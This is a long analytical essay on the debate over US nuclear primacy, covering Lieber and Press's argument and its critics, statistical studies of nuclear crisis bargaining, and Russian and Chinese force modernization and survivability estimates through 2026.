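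In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Lieber and Press took four theories of how much retaliation deterrence requires and compared them with the growth of the Soviet arsenal. The table roughly defines each level of retaliation and gives Lieber and Press's date for it, as reported by Craig and Amadae.

| Years | Soviet capability | Prospect facing an American attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | None (US monopoly) | No nuclear retaliation |
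| 1950–1955 | Existential deterrent | Retaliation is possible |
| 1956–1960 | Minimum deterrent | A few weapons may well get through |
| 1962–1964 | Assured retaliation | Some weapons are sure to get through |
| 1965–1990 | Assured destruction | Enough get through to destroy the country |

Wirtz's threshold corresponds roughly to existential deterrence. Sauer's falls between minimum deterrence, because the force it requires is so small, and assured retaliation, because that force is certain to survive. If the United States was really prepared to strike throughout the 1950s, Wirtz's threshold is too low. Sauer's fits the evidence better, because US plans changed at about the time some retaliation became certain.

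The evidence has two weaknesses. First, a war plan commits a president to much less than an order to attack does, and no president had to decide whether to carry this one out. Second, the plan was meant for a time when a Soviet invasion of Western Europe appeared imminent. American leaders would then have been choosing between the risk of nuclear retaliation and the loss of Europe. In a peacetime first strike, they would be putting American cities at risk when the alternative was continued peace.

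The effect of the alternative can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a first strike would leave Russia with three warheads, which would kill two million Americans, and that a full Russian attack would kill 25 million. If American leaders cared only about American lives, a strike would reduce the expected number of deaths whenever:

chance that Russia will otherwise attack > deaths after a US first strike ÷ deaths in a full Russian attack

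Here the threshold is 2 ÷ 25, or 8 percent. In peacetime the chance of a Russian attack is far below that, so the three warheads deter a first strike. In a severe crisis, a frightened president might put the chance at 10 or 20 percent, and the same three warheads might not be enough. If 100 warheads would survive and could do as much damage as the full attack, striking first would not be the safer choice, however likely a Russian attack seemed. Minimum deterrence therefore works well against an opportunist but much less well against a leader who thinks nuclear war is coming anyway.

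### The nuclear taboo

Sauer gave the nuclear taboo as another reason to think that the United States would not strike. The taboo is the norm that using such destructive weapons is immoral, partly because they kill soldiers and civilians alike. He argued that it had grown stronger with every decade in which no state used nuclear weapons, including during the Vietnam War. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, refused even to consider nuclear options when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about them. In 2006 there were rumours that senior officers had threatened to resign if the government contemplated a nuclear attack on Iran's nuclear facilities. Sauer concluded that the taboo makes nuclear threats less credible and so makes primacy irrelevant.

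Lieber and Press answered that nobody had measured the strength of the nuclear taboo. Nina Tannenwald, whose work they treated as the leading research on it, had shown that it constrained American leaders, but not whether it made nuclear use 20 percent or 80 percent less likely. They added that the United States had violated its taboo against torture after September 11, 2001, and that the nuclear taboo had not stopped the superpowers from spending heavily to protect their arsenals. Tannenwald had also listed seven developments that could destroy the taboo, such as the spread of nuclear weapons and new roles for existing ones. Lieber and Press thought six were already under way.

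Sauer's examples come from wars in which the United States had overwhelming conventional forces and no reason to fear a nuclear attack on its own territory. They show that American officials don't want to use nuclear weapons when they can win without them, but they are little evidence of how a president who believes a rival is about to fire would act. The taboo is still a real obstacle to using primacy for lesser purposes, which account for most coercion between states.

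### Bargaining without an attack

Lantis argued that US primacy had brought almost no coercive leverage. Near primacy over Russia and China had not slowed China's military modernization, restrained Vladimir Putin or persuaded either country to help stop Iran's nuclear programme. He thought the evidence was even clearer for Iraq, Iran and North Korea, over which the United States had complete primacy. Saddam Hussein kept up the illusion of a weapons programme, and shortly before the 2003 invasion he was still "very confident" that the United States would not dare attack. Iran celebrated its progress in enriching uranium, and North Korea continued its nuclear programme.

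These cases are a poor test of primacy. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so any nuclear state trivially had primacy over them. Saddam also misjudged American willingness to fight. He wrongly doubted that the United States would attack with its conventional forces, and a better nuclear arsenal would hardly have changed his mind. Lieber and Press objected that most items on Lantis's list concerned secondary American interests, and that primacy should matter most when vital interests are at stake. They conceded that the spread of nuclear weapons came closer to a vital interest.

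Their own examples were the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In their account, American leaders, reassured by the nuclear balance, forced the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to back down repeatedly over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962. Craig and Amadae argue instead that the United States made major concessions in both crises to avoid war, despite its massive nuclear superiority. Kennedy, for instance, promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

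Cuba is also hard to reconcile with the dates in Lieber and Press's later book. If the Soviet Union had assured retaliation from 1962, the United States had lost primacy by the time of the crisis. The U.S. success might still show that nuclear superiority short of primacy helps, but the United States also had conventional superiority around Cuba, so the effects of the two advantages can't be separated. Berlin is better evidence on this point because the Soviet Union had conventional superiority there.

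Lieber and Press also cited Soviet accounts suggesting that Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba to escape American primacy and the leverage it gave the United States. If so, primacy had some value, but it also helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

### Statistical studies

A few famous crises can't settle the matter, so political scientists have tried to compare many. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, began from the theory of nuclear brinkmanship, in which neither side deliberately starts a nuclear war. Each raises the risk that the crisis will get out of control until one finds the risk too high and backs down. Kroenig argued that nuclear superiority helps a state win this contest by strengthening its resolve.

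A simple version shows how this could work. A state might accept a risk of war up to roughly:

highest acceptable risk ≈ value of winning the dispute ÷ cost of a nuclear war

Suppose both sides value winning at 10, and a nuclear war would cost the superior state 50 and the inferior state 200. The superior state would accept a 20 percent risk of war and the inferior state only 5 percent, so the inferior state would back down first. But if the inferior state valued winning four times as much, it would also accept 20 percent, and the advantage would disappear. This may explain why superiority does so little to stop a government from pursuing something it considers essential to its survival.

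Kroenig tested his theory on 52 nuclear crisis dyads, pairs of nuclear-armed states that opposed each other in a crisis. He found that the state with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional military power and for how states select which crises to enter. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect the outcome. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a book chapter that also analyses 52 dyads, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

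Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann rejected the claim that nuclear superiority helps in crisis bargaining, in a study published in the same issue of *International Organization* as Kroenig's. They examined more than 200 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them to punish an opponent would seriously harm the state that did so. The two sides then debated their findings in a four-part blog exchange that ended with a reply from Kroenig (2013), *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*.

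Both findings can be right because the studies make different comparisons. Kroenig compared stronger and weaker nuclear states within crises, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared threats by states with and without nuclear weapons. A nuclear state may gain little by threatening a country that doesn't believe it would use its weapons, yet do better than its rival in a crisis that both believe could become nuclear.

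Neither study measured primacy directly. Kroenig's superiority concerns only the relative size of arsenals. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-examined his result in *Survivability Not Superiority* and, as the title indicates, emphasized whether a state's forces can survive, which is closer to what Lieber and Press meant by primacy. If survivability explains who wins, Kroenig's finding would not show that adding warheads helps, but a state that can destroy its rival's arsenal could still have an advantage.

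The number of cases is also small. One crisis can supply several dyads, so 52 dyads contain less independent evidence than 52 separate crises would. The United States was also the stronger side in many of the best-known crises, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its arsenal from that of its other advantages. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that some scholars have found that nuclear weapons have no effect on crisis outcomes, while others have found a limited or substantial effect. It attributes the disagreement to crises following different logics, which makes the results depend on which cases scholars choose and how they code them.

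Superiority might also discourage a weaker state from starting a crisis. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tested this possibility, and its results cast doubt on the "nuclear competition school", which holds that the nuclear balance has important political effects. The results held across several measures of the balance. The statistical case for leverage is therefore suggestive at best, and it is weakest for the claim that the balance shapes how rivals behave in general.

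### *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*

In their 2020 book, Lieber and Press argued that nuclear states still compete for military advantage. If a secure retaliatory force made them safe, they should have stopped long ago. Lieber and Press argued that the United States kept trying to regain the ability to win a nuclear war, and that after 75 years of the nuclear age its leaders could hardly still be misunderstanding their situation. They also pointed out that nuclear weapons had not protected their owners from attack. China fought the United States in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain.

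Craig and Amadae answered that the theory of the nuclear revolution is about major war between nuclear powers. None of these attackers had nuclear weapons at the time, and no two great powers have fought a war of conquest against each other since 1945.

They also argued that a policy isn't rational just because a government has followed it for decades. The United States refused to recognize communist China for 30 years, which most historians now regard as a mistake, and fought for a decade in Vietnam. Military planners prepared to win a nuclear war, but political leaders avoided one whenever it became a real possibility. According to Craig and Amadae, political reasons rather than any new Soviet capability led the United States in the 1970s towards a strategy of fighting and winning a nuclear war. President Carter made the change official in 1980.

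This reply defeats the inference that counterforce weapons were useful because states competed to build them. Governments paid for the weapons in the hope of an advantage, but the weapons could still have been useless or harmful. However, Craig and Amadae concede the book's technical claims for the sake of argument, and part of their own account supports Lieber and Press. They write that after the Cold War, the remaining Russian and Chinese arsenals made it too dangerous for the United States even to coerce either country seriously. If so, removing those arsenals would make coercion less dangerous, and true primacy would be worth a great deal. Craig and Amadae's main complaint is that the United States could choose not to pursue primacy, and that pursuing it would probably start an arms race with China.

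### Crises between unequal powers

The state that could be disarmed can also respond in ways that are dangerous for both sides. Lieber and Press expected such a state to keep more weapons on alert. Even Wirtz accepted that a brief chance to disarm the other side might become visible in a crisis, just when the motive for preventive war was strongest.

Besides dispersing its launchers and submarines, a state that fears a disarming strike can let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. That makes an attack on the leadership less useful, but a broken radio link or a frightened officer could then start a nuclear war. The state can also fire first, which looks less irrational to a government that expects to lose its arsenal within minutes.

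Each side's precautions can increase the other's fear. In the earlier illustration, American leaders who cared only about American lives would have reason to strike if they put the chance of a Russian attack above 8 percent. Russian leaders who suspected this would prepare to launch sooner. American intelligence would see the preparations and raise its estimate, perhaps from 5 percent to 10, even though neither government had wanted war. Russian leaders would act the same way even if they were wrong to believe that the United States could disarm them.

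The bargaining value of primacy depends on the same fear. Lieber and Press imagined a war over Taiwan in which American officials privately warned China that putting its nuclear forces on alert could trigger an immediate disarming strike. If the warning worked, it would keep nuclear weapons out of the war and let the United States defend the island with conventional forces. But to comply, China's leaders would have to leave their arsenal exposed to the country that had just threatened to destroy it. They might prefer to disperse it in secret, and the United States would then have to carry out its threat or admit it had been bluffing. Lieber and Press acknowledged that this strategy would involve great risks, similar in some ways to those of the Cuban missile crisis. They took no position on whether the benefits of primacy outweigh its drawbacks.

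## How Moscow responded

Lieber and Press had warned that Russia's vulnerability would grow unless its leaders quickly reversed course. Within weeks, on March 28, 2006, a Russian deputy foreign minister raised the article with the American ambassador, William Burns, and two days later Putin's foreign policy adviser did the same. Burns answered that the article gave Lieber and Press's views, not the government's, and badly misrepresented American policy. His confidential cable on these meetings, U.S. Embassy Moscow's *U.S. NUCLEAR PRIMACY ARTICLE HITS A NERVE* (2006), is a good record of what Russians were saying in private and in the press.

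Russians who responded to the article claimed that its calculation was wrong, that it was a signal from Washington, and that Russia had to spend more on nuclear weapons. They often made all three claims at once.

### The reaction of spring 2006

Ivan Safranchuk, a Moscow nuclear analyst, surveyed the critics a few months later in *Beyond MAD* (2006). He reported that the technical experts, including Viktor Esin, Vladimir Dvorkin and Podvig, argued that Lieber and Press had underestimated Russia's forces and its early-warning system. Dvorkin, a former defence ministry official, told the press that the article exaggerated Russia's inability to deter but was more accurate in describing a general decline. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov called the article "not serious".

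A Russian commentator argued in WPS's *A NUCLEAR STORM IN A TEACUP* that the authors deserved thanks, and that the Russian media had mistaken their warning against American superiority for a celebration of it. He still rejected their conclusion. Even if the modeled chance of retaliation were below one in a thousand, he wrote, no government could base its policy on that, because the unlikely case might happen on the first try. He also considered the poor readiness of Russia's submarines and bombers irrelevant, since only the land-based missiles were tasked with launching on warning. The submarines would still matter, however, if the order to launch came too late.

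Many in Moscow suspected that Washington had sent a signal. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, called the article a way of putting pressure on Russian politicians. Alexei Arbatov, a former deputy chairman of the Duma's defence committee, told American diplomats that its appearance in Foreign Affairs made it seem like a "semi-official statement". He said some in the Kremlin connected it with other recent slights, such as the accusation that Russia had passed military information to Saddam Hussein. The American embassy found that Russian officials and experts knew the article was not formal policy but suspected that someone in the US government had sponsored it, or at least agreed with it.

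None of them produced evidence of sponsorship, and their theories about the motive varied. Ivanov said some Americans must dislike Russia's good relations with China. Sergei Karaganov, a prominent strategist, suggested the article might be meant to damage those relations by showing China how weak Russia was, or to trick Russia into wasting money on weapons.

Yegor Gaidar, a liberal former prime minister, expected the opposite effect on China. Writing in the Financial Times on March 29, he reported that the article had "an explosive effect" and that even Russian analysts who weren't usually anti-American took it for the official American view. He wrote that anyone who wanted to drive Russia and China into cooperating on missile and nuclear technology could hardly have found a more elegant way. According to Safranchuk's summary, Gaidar also feared for Russia's pro-Western liberals. His argument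 is stronger than the conspiracy theories because it doesn't depend on who was behind the article.

Calls for more weapons spending soon followed. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II* reported in April that Putin had promised to increase it and called the minimum force needed for deterrence a top priority. Vitaly Shlykov, a former military intelligence analyst, thought Lieber and Press's article had hurt Putin's prestige and that he would now spend whatever was necessary. At a press conference, Arbatov said he wanted Russia to build about 30 Topol-M missiles a year instead of eight, and he gave the same three percentages for Russia's decline that Lieber and Press had published and Podvig had criticized. The commentator who wanted to thank the authors suspected that the outcry was a lobbying campaign for the defence budget.

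A critic who rejects the calculation has no obvious reason to cite it when asking for more missiles. Ivashov avoided this contradiction by saying that primacy was a fiction for now but could become real if Russia neglected its defences. Safranchuk took a similar view of MAD itself. He argued that no government would choose to leave its own people open to destruction, so the United States had accepted MAD only because the Soviet Union forced it to. If Russia stopped making MAD unavoidable, American voters would eventually want out. He concluded that supporters of arms control should urge Russia to strengthen its forces instead of relying on American restraint. But like Sauer, he thought the prospect of one nuclear explosion in a large American city would deter the United States. If so, the large effort he recommended would be unnecessary.

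### Missile defence as a second line of attack

Colonel General Nikolai Solovtsov, who commanded Russia's strategic rocket forces, focused on the article's idea that missile defence could serve as a shield for a first strike. He said Russia could build missiles that would get past any such system.

A missile defence too small to stop a full Russian attack might still stop retaliation by the few weapons that survived an American first strike. Suppose the United States has 40 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. Against 1,000 warheads, they would stop about 20. Against five warheads, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping all five would be about 98 percent. This is why Russian planners can object to a defence that couldn't protect the United States from their whole arsenal.

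The attacker's advantage disappears if the surviving missiles carry good decoys. If nine convincing decoys accompany each of the five warheads, the same 40 interceptors face 50 targets and stop about two warheads on average. The chance of stopping all five falls to about 1 percent. Decoys and evasive warheads defeat missile defences, so even a handful of surviving missiles is useful for retaliation. This partly offsets the accuracy of American warheads.

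Moscow has complained most about missile defence, which Arbatov, in *Challenges of the New Nuclear Era*, described as the main threat that Russian leaders perceived, ahead of precision weapons. The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such systems, and had justified its European defences by pointing to Iran. When it kept working on them after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Putin said the Americans had deceived Russia. Arbatov thought the European system could do little against Russian missiles, and reported that nearly all retired Russian professionals agreed. He could not tell whether the leadership sincerely believed otherwise. He suspected that serving officers were fitting their estimates to what they thought the Kremlin wanted to hear. But he also faulted the United States for refusing any technical limits on a programme with no stated end point.

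The American Golden Dome programme has made the Russian complaint more credible. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 as a defence against attacks by major powers as well as small states, with interceptors in space, and in May he put the cost at $175 billion. Space-based interceptors would try to hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release warheads and decoys. Only some of the satellites would be within reach of a launch site at any moment, so many missiles fired together could overwhelm them, but a few could not. If the system worked, it would therefore be most useful against a small retaliation by the missiles that survived a first strike.

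### Conventional weapons and the "disarming strike"

Arbatov ranks long-range conventional weapons accurate enough to attack nuclear forces as Russia's second worry. In 2014 Putin said that deep nuclear cuts would give a clear advantage to the countries that led in such weapons, and that a "first global disarming strike may become tempting". Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, cited a Pentagon war game in which 3,000 to 4,000 precision weapons destroyed 80 to 90 percent of Russia's strategic forces in six hours.

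Even if Rogozin's figures were right, they would describe damage limitation, not primacy. If Russia had 1,550 deployed warheads and lost the same share of them, 155 to 310 would remain. Arbatov cited independent Russian research that found the threat grossly exaggerated. A conventional strike would need long preparation and repeated attacks over days or weeks, and Russia could answer with nuclear weapons at any point. He took one variant more seriously, a sudden attack on Russia's leaders when they were outside their bunkers. It would kill few other people, so the attacker might hope to escape massive retaliation. Arbatov thought this scenario could explain the Kremlin's emphasis on precision weapons.

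Later statements show the same concern. In 2020 Russia published conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, including an attack, nuclear or not, on sites whose loss would prevent nuclear retaliation. In December 2022 Putin told reporters in Bishkek that the United States had a concept of a disarming strike, and suggested that Russia might consider adopting it. In 2015 he had said that the streets of Leningrad taught him to strike first when a fight was inevitable. Such remarks may be meant to frighten as much as to inform, so they are weak evidence of what he believes about the balance of forces.

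In June 2025 Ukraine carried out a small-scale attack on Russia's nuclear forces, using drones launched from lorries inside Russia to destroy or damage strategic bombers at several air bases. The attack showed that an enemy can prepare a precise conventional strike deep in Russia without being noticed. It provides little evidence about the vulnerability of silos or submarines, because bombers are the easiest targets in the arsenal.

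### The weapons announced in 2018

In his annual address on March 1, 2018, Putin presented a group of new weapons that he said no defence could stop. Four of them matter for the strategic balance:

- **Sarmat** is a heavy silo-based ICBM, built to replace the Soviet SS-18.
- **Avangard** is a glider that a heavy ICBM lifts to high speed. It then manoeuvres towards its target instead of following a predictable arc.
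- **Poseidon** is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead.
- **Burevestnik** is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, for which Russia claims a global range.

Putin's new weapons have a mixed record. Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, reported technical problems and delays in several of the programmes. Digi24's *Amenințări și teste eșuate*, a Romanian account of the same weapons, notes that nobody has independently confirmed Avangard's claimed speed of more than 20 times the speed of sound. Two shorter-range missiles on its list, Kinzhal and Zircon, have hit targets in Ukraine with conventional warheads, but Ukraine says it has shot down some of the supposedly unstoppable Kinzhals. Putin announced a successful Burevestnik test in 2023, but the Associated Press's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that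 many Western experts were sceptical of the weapon. Russia claimed a much longer flight in October 2025.

Sarmat is the most important of the four because it can carry so many warheads, officially 10 to 15. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Росія почала розгортати міжконтинентальні ракети "Сармат"* (2026) lists a first successful flight in April 2022, an explosion in the silo in September 2024, a probable crash soon after launch in November 2025, and a second success on May 12, 2026. The commander of the rocket forces then told Putin that the missile could be on combat duty by the end of the year.

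The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, has examined satellite images of a missile base at Uzhur in Siberia. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, explains that an image from June shows an empty loading vehicle beside a silo, which suggests that crews had already lowered part of a Sarmat missile into it. The missile doesn't appear in the image. The institute also raised the possibility of a third successful test in the autumn, but UNN's *Russia may have secretly tested the "Sarmat" nuclear missile* cites other analysts who see no sign of a launch in the pictures. The Sarmat has had two confirmed successes in four years, so it would be a poor basis for retaliation if Russia had nothing else.

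### The end of New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, Washington showed no interest because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was enlarging its own, and would accept a new agreement only if China joined. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

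By July the two governments still had no agreement. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington had let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), a report by Russian state media. He apparently meant the stored warheads that the United States could put back on its missiles. His complaint is about counterforce, since several hundred more warheads would make up much of the US shortfall in an attack on Russia's silos. It is also convenient for Russia, which can load stored warheads of its own.

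In October the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous and urged new talks, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*. Moscow wants the talks to take account of British and French weapons too. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. In a joint declaration, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals.

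### What drove the modernization

Most of the Russian programmes are too old to be a response to the article, and several address missile defence more directly than they address a disarming strike. This history therefore does not clearly show a Russian response to American primacy.

| Programme | When it began or became known | Use against missile defence | Use against a disarming strike |
|---|---|---|---|
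| Mobile Topol-M | First mobile regiment due in 2006 | Evasive warheads | Yes, when out of garrison |
| Bulava missile and new submarines | In development by 2006 | Can fly a low trajectory | Yes, when at sea |
| Avangard | Glider research from the late 1970s, flight tests in 1991–1992 | Main purpose | Little, since it sits on silo missiles |
| Sarmat | Early 2000s | Decoys, and a route over the South Pole | Little, since it sits in a silo |
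| Poseidon | Public by 2015 | Avoids it underwater | Yes, if its submarine is at sea |
| Air-Space Defence | New armed service in 2011 | None | Yes, against aircraft and cruise missiles |

Arbatov traces the glider to a Soviet project that sped up in the mid-1980s in response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Russian experts told The Christian Science Monitor in 2006 that America's 2001 decision to leave the ABM Treaty had made Moscow determined to build missiles that could penetrate any defence. Poseidon is the only new strategic weapon in the table whose development may have begun after 2006. Arms Control Wonk's collection *Putin's wonder weapons* shows that Jeffrey Lewis was writing about it by November 2015, but its first public appearance doesn't establish when that work began.

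The age of Russia's missiles explains much of the rest. The SS-18 version that Sarmat is to replace entered service in 1988, and LB.ua reports that Russia has kept its liquid-fuelled missiles in service more than 20 years past their planned lives. Russia would therefore have needed a new missile even if American warheads had never improved. Status also mattered. Safranchuk wrote that in the 1990s Russians thought the United States would harm them if they had no nuclear weapons, but by 2006 they thought it would ignore them instead.

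If Russia feared US counterforce, it would show this most clearly by spending money to help its weapons survive an attack, especially where the same money could have bought more warheads. It would move warheads from silos to mobile launchers and submarines, and keep more of these on patrol. Even better evidence would be planning documents showing that Russia chose what to buy based on estimates of how many weapons would survive, but no such documents are public.

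Some of Russia's behaviour is consistent with concern about a disarming US strike. Von Hippel noticed an increase in patrols, though recovering budgets could also explain it. The air defence programme is stronger evidence. Arbatov calls it the largest single part of the armament programme that ran to 2020, with 20 percent of the 23 trillion rubles. In 2013 Putin called an efficient Air-Space Defence "a guarantee of survivability of our strategic deterrent force", and only the United States could threaten that survivability.

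Sarmat, a silo-based missile that can carry ten warheads, suggests that Moscow felt safe from a disarming strike. An attacker who aims four warheads at its silo can destroy ten. A government preoccupied with a disarming strike would not want to concentrate its weapons like this unless it expected to launch them on warning or fire first. But Arbatov argues that Soviet planners never judged a weapon by whether it suited a first or a second strike, and he doubts that Russian planners do so today. If he is right, the decision to build Sarmat doesn't show that Moscow felt safe.

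On this evidence, fear of American counterforce shaped Russia's air defences and probably its patrols, while missile defence and the age of the Soviet arsenal account for most of the new missiles. The article may have helped those in Moscow who wanted to build them faster. Russia was making eight Topol-Ms a year in 2006, and in 2015 Putin promised more than 40 new ICBMs in a single year. But much else happened in those nine years, including a war in Ukraine.

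### The forecast of 150 missiles

Moscow had announced a 35 percent cut, which would have reduced the 549 ICBMs in the 2006 model to about 357 by 2010. Lieber and Press gave a figure of as few as 150, citing outside experts who expected cuts of 50 to 75 percent. Cuts of that size would have left between 137 and 275.

Public estimates for 2010 and 2011 ranged from roughly 300 to 370 missiles. The force had shrunk about as much as Moscow had said it would, and it was at least twice as large as the lowest forecast. Lieber and Press had qualified their claim with "possibly" and had said Russia would grow more vulnerable unless it changed course, so the number alone doesn't refute them. But by 2010 few of the later programmes had delivered anything. The experts' forecast failed mainly because Russia kept old missiles in service longer than they expected, which Lieber and Press had said it could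 not do indefinitely.

Their forecast for submarines was more accurate. They thought it likely that no new missile submarine would be operational until after 2008, the year Russia planned to send the first Bulava missiles to sea. The first of the new class joined the fleet only in 2013.

Public estimates in 2025 put the Russian force at about 330 ICBMs and 1,700 deployed strategic warheads. The ICBM count is about 40 percent lower than in the 2006 model, but still more than twice the 150 that was expected to make an American first strike easier.

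## China's vulnerability and Beijing's response

Lieber and Press considered China easier to disarm than Russia. In 2006 its 18 long-range missiles sat unfuelled in silos, with their warheads stored elsewhere, and it had no early-warning system to show its leaders when to prepare the missiles for launch. Lieber and Press concluded that a US strike could destroy the whole force even if China had put it on alert, and that this vulnerability was unlikely to change within a decade.

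Their claim about an alerted Chinese force went further than anything they said about Russia, which could hide launchers and submarines in a crisis. In 2006 China had almost no nuclear forces it could hide. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), the American scholars Glaser and Fetter describe China's only missile submarine as ineffective and apparently always in port. China's first mobile ICBM, the DF-31, entered service in 2006 but could not reach any major American city.

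China had mobile missiles that could hit Japan, Taiwan and Guam, and these would have been much harder to destroy. The strict definition of primacy covers all of an adversary's nuclear forces, so the United States may not have had it even over China. At best it could protect its own cities, but not its allies or its bases in the region.

### How much of the force would survive

By 2016, China had roughly 20 silo-based missiles, called DF-5s. Glaser and Fetter calculated that if US intelligence had located every silo, an attack with as few as ten Trident missiles would have a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying all the DF-5s, and it was virtually certain that no more than two would survive. China had camouflaged the silos and had reportedly built decoys, but Glaser and Fetter thought cautious Chinese planners had to assume that the United States knew where the real silos were.

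By then China also had about 25 DF-31As, a version of the mobile missile with enough range to reach the American west coast. In peacetime it kept the missiles in garrison and stored their warheads separately, so a surprise attack might well have caught them there. Glaser and Fetter considered a surprise attack in peacetime implausible and instead asked how many missiles would survive a US strike during a severe crisis or a conventional war.

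The DF-31A launcher is the largest vehicle on Chinese roads, travels with a convoy and almost certainly can't leave the pavement. The United States might destroy all 25 launchers with 25 weapons if it found them parked, but it would need 100 to 300 if they were moving along roads in predictable directions. Glaser and Fetter expected that China could keep the United States from finding the launchers and that all 25 would probably survive. This depends on China putting its missiles on alert early, launching from unprepared sites, avoiding detection in the field, and still being able to send orders after an attack on its command system. Glaser and Fetter acknowledged that US damage limitation would probably be much more effective if any of these assumptions failed.

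Of 25 surviving missiles, about 20 would launch successfully at 80 percent reliability. The United States had 44 interceptors, enough to fire two at each warhead. Glaser and Fetter gave each interceptor a 30 percent chance of success, so each warhead would have a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of getting past both, and about ten would reach the United States. If China used decoys and attacked the tracking radars, almost all 20 would get through.

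Researchers at the RAND Corporation, whose figures Glaser and Fetter cite, estimated that the number of surviving Chinese warheads rose from 6 in 2003 to between 15 and 27 in 2017 for a force on low alert, and from 15 to between 41 and 72 for a force on high alert.

The Chinese strategist Wu Riqiang was less confident about his country's forces. In *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020), he used a simplified nuclear exchange model to test whether China could have retaliated against a Soviet strike in 1984 and against American strikes in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". In a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, he said the United States was very unlikely to push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level. This is only modest reassurance, because his model found that China's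 retaliation was uncertain in 2010.

These estimates count against the 2006 forecast, at least for a crisis. Lieber and Press had said that China's forces would be vulnerable even on alert and that this was unlikely to change by 2016. But Glaser and Fetter and RAND both estimated that by then China could expect dozens of warheads to survive if its forces were on alert. Lieber and Press had underestimated how quickly China would deploy mobile missiles. They were right that China's habits would leave those missiles exposed in peacetime, because it still kept them in garrison without their warheads. RAND's low-alert figures suggest, however, that some would get through even after a surprise attack.

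### The case against damage limitation

Glaser and Fetter also argued that the United States should not try to preserve its ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation, because the attempt would probably fail, would bring little benefit if it succeeded, and would be dangerous either way.

Glaser and Fetter first defined what would count as success in limiting damage to the United States. The level of retaliation that deters a government is much lower than the level at which further damage stops mattering to it. The prospect of losing one city would deter an American president from almost anything, yet losing ten cities would still be far better than losing a hundred. A president who expected an all-out Chinese attack would have to choose between waiting, which might mean suffering a first strike, and attacking, which would certainly mean suffering retaliation. Glaser and Fetter therefore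 used a range of retaliation. At the lower end, ten warheads would hit ten cities. At the upper end, the attack would have the destructive power of 40 one-megaton warheads, enough to kill about 20 percent of the US population.

In 2016 the United States could keep the damage below the upper limit, but not the lower one, by destroying China's large silo-based warheads. Glaser and Fetter expected even the upper limit to be nearly impossible to meet by 2030, when China was forecast to have about 100 mobile ICBMs. With 300-kiloton warheads and 80 percent reliability, these could deliver the equivalent of 36 one-megaton warheads.

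They thought China could defeat each new American system if it chose to. A constellation of radar satellites able to track its launchers would cost at least $100 billion, and China could counter it with decoys, mountainous terrain or tunnels. Cheap imaging satellites would be harder to defeat, although they work only in daylight and clear weather. China could blind missile defence radars by exploding a nuclear weapon in space. Its submarines were the exception, because they were about as noisy as Soviet submarines of the 1970s and would have to sail for almost two weeks to get within missile range of the continental United States.

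Austin Long, Brendan Green and Matthew Kroenig, whose earlier work provides much of the case for damage limitation, challenged Glaser and Fetter in *International Security* in 2017. Long and Green had shown that the Soviet Union also knew how to protect its forces but often failed to do so, which Glaser and Fetter call a reasonable counterpoint. Glaser and Fetter also left out stealthy drones and networked ground sensors, two of the technologies on which Long and Green relied. Their conclusion that China would win the competition therefore depends on their judgement of how well China will operate its forces, and it accounts for only some of the sensors those forces may face.

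They argue that damage limitation would bring only small benefits because the United States can already deter China without it. China has no obvious reason to attack the American homeland, and the warheads on a single US submarine could kill more than 80 million people. Japan is protected by the sea and by strong American and Japanese conventional forces, so the United States doesn't need to threaten nuclear escalation to defend it the way it did for West Germany.

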